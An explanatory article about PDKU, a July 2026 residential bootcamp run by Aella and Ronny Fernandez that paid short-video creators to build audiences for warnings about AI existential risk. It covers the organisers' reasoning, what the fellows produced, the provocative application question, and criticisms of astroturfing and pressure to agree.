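Ronny Fernandez, who founded PDKU with her, thinks she gets around this by judging questions for herself. In *Why I'm Teaching TikTokers About Existential Risk*, on his Substack, ratorthodox, he wrote that he and Aella are both willing to look straight at a question and keep their view of it separate from expert and prevailing opinion. He admitted that this sometimes goes wrong. It is also of limited help to someone who lacks the technical knowledge to check an argument. Speaking for Aella as well as himself, he wrote that they would "almost certainly" campaign for faster AI development if they came to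 think society had grown too cautious.

In an interview with The San Francisco Standard on 22 April 2026, just after applications for PDKU opened, Aella compared AI to nuclear bombs and said it could be "world-altering". The comparison conveys the scale of what she fears better than how it would happen. People who worry about AI doom mostly fear systems that act against the wishes of everyone, including their makers, whereas a bomb has to be launched by somebody. She also criticised the people who usually explain the danger, saying that the year before she had watched "nerds try to communicate" and fail to get the concepts across.

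### Why the experts needed help

Fernandez's account of how PDKU began fits Aella's. As he understands it, she was consulting for a conventional organisation that communicates about AI risk. She watched its staff prepare for a talk or a launch, felt they were doing it badly, and decided to start her own programme.

Others in the movement had reached a similar view. The video essayist CJ the X, who has advised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, once told people at a MIRI retreat that "everyone hates you guys". CJ heard that this rant was the reason PDKU existed, which Fernandez called "about 40% true". According to Transformer, CJ complains that the people who warn that AI might kill everybody also love it and use it more than anyone else CJ knows. People who distrust Silicon Valley therefore distrust them too.

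Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest crowd small enough to fit into a couple of train carriages. One sign called for a pause "if you aren't CONSISTENTLY CANDID". To get the joke, a passer-by had to know the phrase OpenAI's board used when it dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023.

Winsome Marketing, a marketing blog, agreed with Aella's diagnosis, saying that almost nobody in AI safety was using short videos effectively. Several organisations were trying, including the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It had funded 30 projects since launching a digital media accelerator in 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Some creators who worked with such groups posted mostly about other things, and their videos did not always mention the most dire forecasts. PDKU went further by letting its participants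 ignore AI altogether.

### Fernandez's doubts

On 10 April 2026, a few days before PDKU was due to launch, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about existential risk from AI, the risk that AI wipes out humanity or ruins its future. Fernandez condemned the attack and saw that the suspect seemed to hold ideas much like the ones he was about to promote. He told Aella that he might drop the project and try to talk her out of it too, then spent eight hours thinking it over.

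He already had reservations. He says people like himself promote a "moral panic", a term he uses even for panics that may be justified, and he thinks such people have a poor record. He therefore wants to argue only in ways he would accept from people on the wrong side of history. Short videos make this difficult because they leave little room for qualifications and tend to spread by making viewers angry. Sceptics also judge a cause by the average argument they hear for it, so many weak arguments can do harm even if each reaches somebody new.

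Treating the problem as a trade-off persuaded Fernandez to go ahead. Every possible video would get two scores, one for how well it leaves viewers reasoning and one for how much it adds to public pressure for action. Some videos are efficient, meaning that nobody could raise one score without lowering the other. An essay on LessWrong might score very well on reasoning but reach almost nobody. Fernandez argues that the best choice is unlikely to be at either extreme. Even the popular video makers he admires, such as Rob Miles, mostly reach technically minded men in their twenties and thirties, so he saw room to put more weight on reach.

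This shows that a programme could reasonably give up some rigour, but not that PDKU gives up the right amount. Fernandez says this too, and expects to give up either too much or too little.

His other argument is weaker. He holds that a simple case for doing something should beat a convoluted case against it unless the case against is exceptionally strong. His simple case is that AI companies are gambling with everyone's lives and that people should know. But campaigners in the 1980s panic over Dungeons & Dragons, which he mentions himself, could have said that a game was endangering children and that parents should know. The rule favours whoever is alarmed, whether or not the alarm is justified, so it fails the test he set for his own principles.

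He will not tolerate deliberate deception or incitement to violence, and PDKU's conduct policy was to ban misleading content and incitement. If a creator spreads an error that a little checking would have caught, he will explain the mistake, perhaps several times, and eventually disown the creator if they keep repeating it. He worries most about cases where he thinks a creator is making the audience reason worse but can't prove it or say exactly how, and in those cases he prefers to be lenient.

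### How the bootcamp worked

PDKU was a residential bootcamp, though some short descriptions call it a platform on which creators post videos about AI doom. Participants, known as fellows, lived rent-free at Lighthaven for July 2026 and had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day. Anyone who had not posted by 11:59 pm had to leave. The videos could be about anything, as long as they were not needlessly cruel or "neglectfully misinformed".

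Gazetteer SF's *Aella wants to know how you’d defile a cow* reported that each fellow was also to receive a $2,000 stipend. The organisers offered $20,000 in prizes. MIRI paid part of the cost, and keltan, one of the organisers, works there. Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and CJ the X came to Lighthaven as mentors. The musician Grimes, who had promoted the programme in a TikTok video with Aella, joined by video call.

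Aella and Fernandez made almost all the admissions decisions. The fellows they chose included an opera singer, a former journalist and a 19-year-old Chilean law student with nearly 100,000 followers for science videos in Spanish. A few were rationalists who hated short videos but cared enough about AI risk to make them. Nearly every fellow who spoke to Transformer said they had applied because of Aella.

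The organisers had trouble convincing fellows that they did not have to talk about AI. They reasoned that an audience trusts a creator for being a particular person with particular interests, and loses that trust if the creator suddenly becomes a campaigner. One fellow, Tyler Alterman, had spent the 2010s as a professional effective altruist and said he had made himself a "cause zombie". He thought that if a pop star with hundreds of millions of followers abruptly took up AI safety, many fans would be put off.

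The organisers also hoped that some fellows would become famous and stay friendly, so that the movement could ask for their help later. Fernandez expected famous friends to attract others, since people like to go where interesting people already are. So even a video about nothing in particular could count as useful to PDKU. This also makes the programme hard to judge, because the benefit might come years later or never.

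### What the fellows produced

Nearly 60 people posting daily for a month would have made about 1,800 videos if nobody dropped out. Most fellows never had a video go viral. The most viewed video on PDKU's feed was a sketch about a woman whose best friend welcomes her warmly until she admits to texting her ex-boyfriend. Another popular video showed a fellow trying to make salt from his tears.

Avisha NessAiver, a science communicator, had the biggest success on the subject of AI. His TikTok video correcting false claims about how much water data centres use got more than 6 million views and over 800,000 likes, and he followed it with another that added nuance. Transformer notes that an influential Substack essay by Andy Masley on the same subject got 452 likes. Likes are much easier to get on TikTok, so the ratio exaggerates the difference in influence, but the video plainly reached people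 the essay would not have.

However, the video is awkward evidence that PDKU is achieving its main purpose, because NessAiver doesn't mention extinction in it and he rebuts one of the more popular reasons for disliking AI. It may have shown viewers that he corrects errors even when they favour critics of the industry, which would make a later warning from him more credible. He was also experienced enough when he arrived to pass for a mentor, so the video's merits can't all be attributed to the bootcamp.

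Avalon Warren is closer to what the organisers had hoped for. She has more than 1.3 million followers across Instagram and TikTok and used to post mostly about hair, make-up and fashion. By the end of the programme she had chosen to post about a security breach involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. That was only one post, and it would take some months to see whether she keeps returning to the subject and whether her followers stay.

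keltan proposed a stricter measure. He hoped PDKU would get more views per dollar than the same money would have bought in advertising. If every fellow received the stipend, stipends and prizes came to nearly $140,000. At an assumed advertising price of $10 per thousand views, that money would buy almost 14 million views, more than twice the minimum figure for NessAiver's video. The true target is higher, because this leaves out a month's housing, food and staff. And if only views of videos about AI risk count, it is higher still in practice, since many of the most watched videos were about something else.

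The nearest comparison is the Frame Fellowship, another Bay Area programme for people who make content about AI safety. Its eight-week course began in January 2026 and was about twice as long as PDKU. Its website was far more sober, with plain white text on black, while PDKU's had rainbow Comic Sans and floating sparkles. Total views would be a poor way to choose between the two styles because audience sizes are so uneven that one lucky video can decide the result, much as one very high earner distorts the average income on OnlyFans.

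When Transformer published its article, the organisers had not yet done a full review, though their website already had a button to apply "next time". keltan thought the main achievement was finding valuable people nobody had noticed and getting them to work on the most important problem. Before the programme started, Fernandez had said he was open to concluding that it was not worth running twice.

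### The application form

The form took about half an hour and required a short video. The last question, which was compulsory, was whether applicants would rather have sex with a live cow or a dead one, and why. It became the best-known thing about PDKU. After Grimes promoted the programme in May, commenters asked what the catch was in a free month with a stipend, and some called it a cult or worse. Gazetteer SF's reporter attributed some of this to trolls who dislike a woman writing openly about sex, but did not admire Aella either, and wondered about having the hosts as "wardens for 30 days".

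Many people worried about AI risk begged the organisers to remove the question. keltan defended it as a way for people who would be shocked by the company to rule themselves out before they arrived. Fernandez said it made clear that PDKU had no public relations or human resources department. In his ratorthodox essay, he wrote that the question had also reassured him during his eight hours of doubt. He believes that his and Aella's taste for provocation and their intellectual honesty come from the same "latent variable", an unseen trait. He also thought their public image would guarantee that they never took money from Anthropic, a leading AI company.

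The factor analysis Aella uses on her surveys is based on the idea of a latent variable. She needs thousands of answers to say that two traits go together, while Fernandez is generalising from two people. Plenty of provocative people are careless with the truth. keltan's defence is more convincing, since a warning on the form is better than a nasty surprise in a shared house. But PDKU wanted people who could speak to audiences unlike the rationalists, and the question screened out applicants who didn't share the hosts' sense of humour.

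### Paid voices and pressure to agree

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen responded to the call for applications by describing the core of the AI doom movement as "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". His own firm had finished an eight-week bootcamp for content creators a couple of weeks before, which makes him a poor spokesman for the objection. The objection still stands, because paying for what looks like spontaneous public feeling is known as astroturfing.

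Most fellows were unbothered by the charge of astroturfing. One, Camden, agreed that PDKU met "the technical definition". Another, Wyn, replied that artists have always needed someone's money and that audiences still decide whom they like. This is a fair defence of sponsored art, but it doesn't address the main concern about persuasion, that viewers may not know who paid. Anyone who read about PDKU could learn that MIRI supported it, but someone scrolling through TikTok might not have read about it. The charge is weaker because fellows could choose their subjects, but the hope of calling on them later strengthens it.

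Fernandez brought up the pressure to agree before Transformer's reporter asked about it. He said that fellows who think he or Aella is cool have a reason to agree with them, and that a programme that does not try very hard to avoid becoming "an indoctrination camp" will become one by accident. He said he would encourage a fellow to argue against taking existential risk seriously, but the reporter watched hundreds of PDKU videos and saw none that made that argument.

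Pressure is only one explanation for that. People who think AI doom is nonsense are unlikely to apply to a bootcamp called Plz Don't Kill Us, and fellows who arrived with no opinion had just spent a month hearing one side from people they liked. Asking fellows for their views before they arrived, at the end, and again some months later would help separate these effects, and Aella is better placed than most organisers to write that questionnaire.

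The informality that fellows enjoyed also left them with few formal protections. Fernandez wrote a conduct policy that discouraged relationships across differences in power, but declined to show it to the reporter. When asked who enforced it, he mentioned a community health lead but gave no name. At one evening party, where guests sampled unpleasant experiences for fun, volunteers lined up to be waterboarded. Nobody was hurt, and the two people who brought the activity were not fellows. Fernandez said the organisers only learned of it afterwards. But more than a dozen fellows told the reporter they were having an unusually good time, and none that the reporter asked said otherwise.

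### A warning without a villain

CJ the X, one of PDKU's own mentors, raised the most fundamental objection, suspecting that PDKU could only reach people who already agreed with its founders. Aella and Fernandez are libertarians who generally oppose telling the government what to do, except on AI development. CJ called them "obscenely permissive of everything" up to the point where everyone dies in a science-fiction catastrophe. An argument against billionaires might appeal to people on the left, and one about AI weakening traditional families might appeal to people on the right, but PDKU made neither argument and had no enemy to point to.

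The organisers had deliberately avoided partisan arguments. They picked fellows with different politics so that the programme would not carry a polarising message, and a campaign that blamed billionaires would lose the audience that admires them. But most people who are angry about AI are not angry about extinction. Becca, the opera singer, said that friends with no interest in AI feel an automatic "ick" when it comes up, and that she felt it herself at a protest in San Francisco that July. Some of the posters there had come from PDKU, including one that demanded "our glorious transhumanist future back". Transhumanism is the hope of using technology to overcome human limits, so the slogan was unlikely to win over people who resent Silicon Valley for meddling in their lives.

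The Future of Life Institute has tried another approach, drawing up a declaration with priorities such as "Keeping Humans In Charge" and "Accountability for AI companies" and getting labour unions and a conservative think tank to sign it. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that these allies do not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. They can support the same rules for their own reasons, which is close to what CJ wanted from PDKU. CJ kept telling the organisers they needed to lose control of the narrative, but was not convinced they were "willing to let go of being right".
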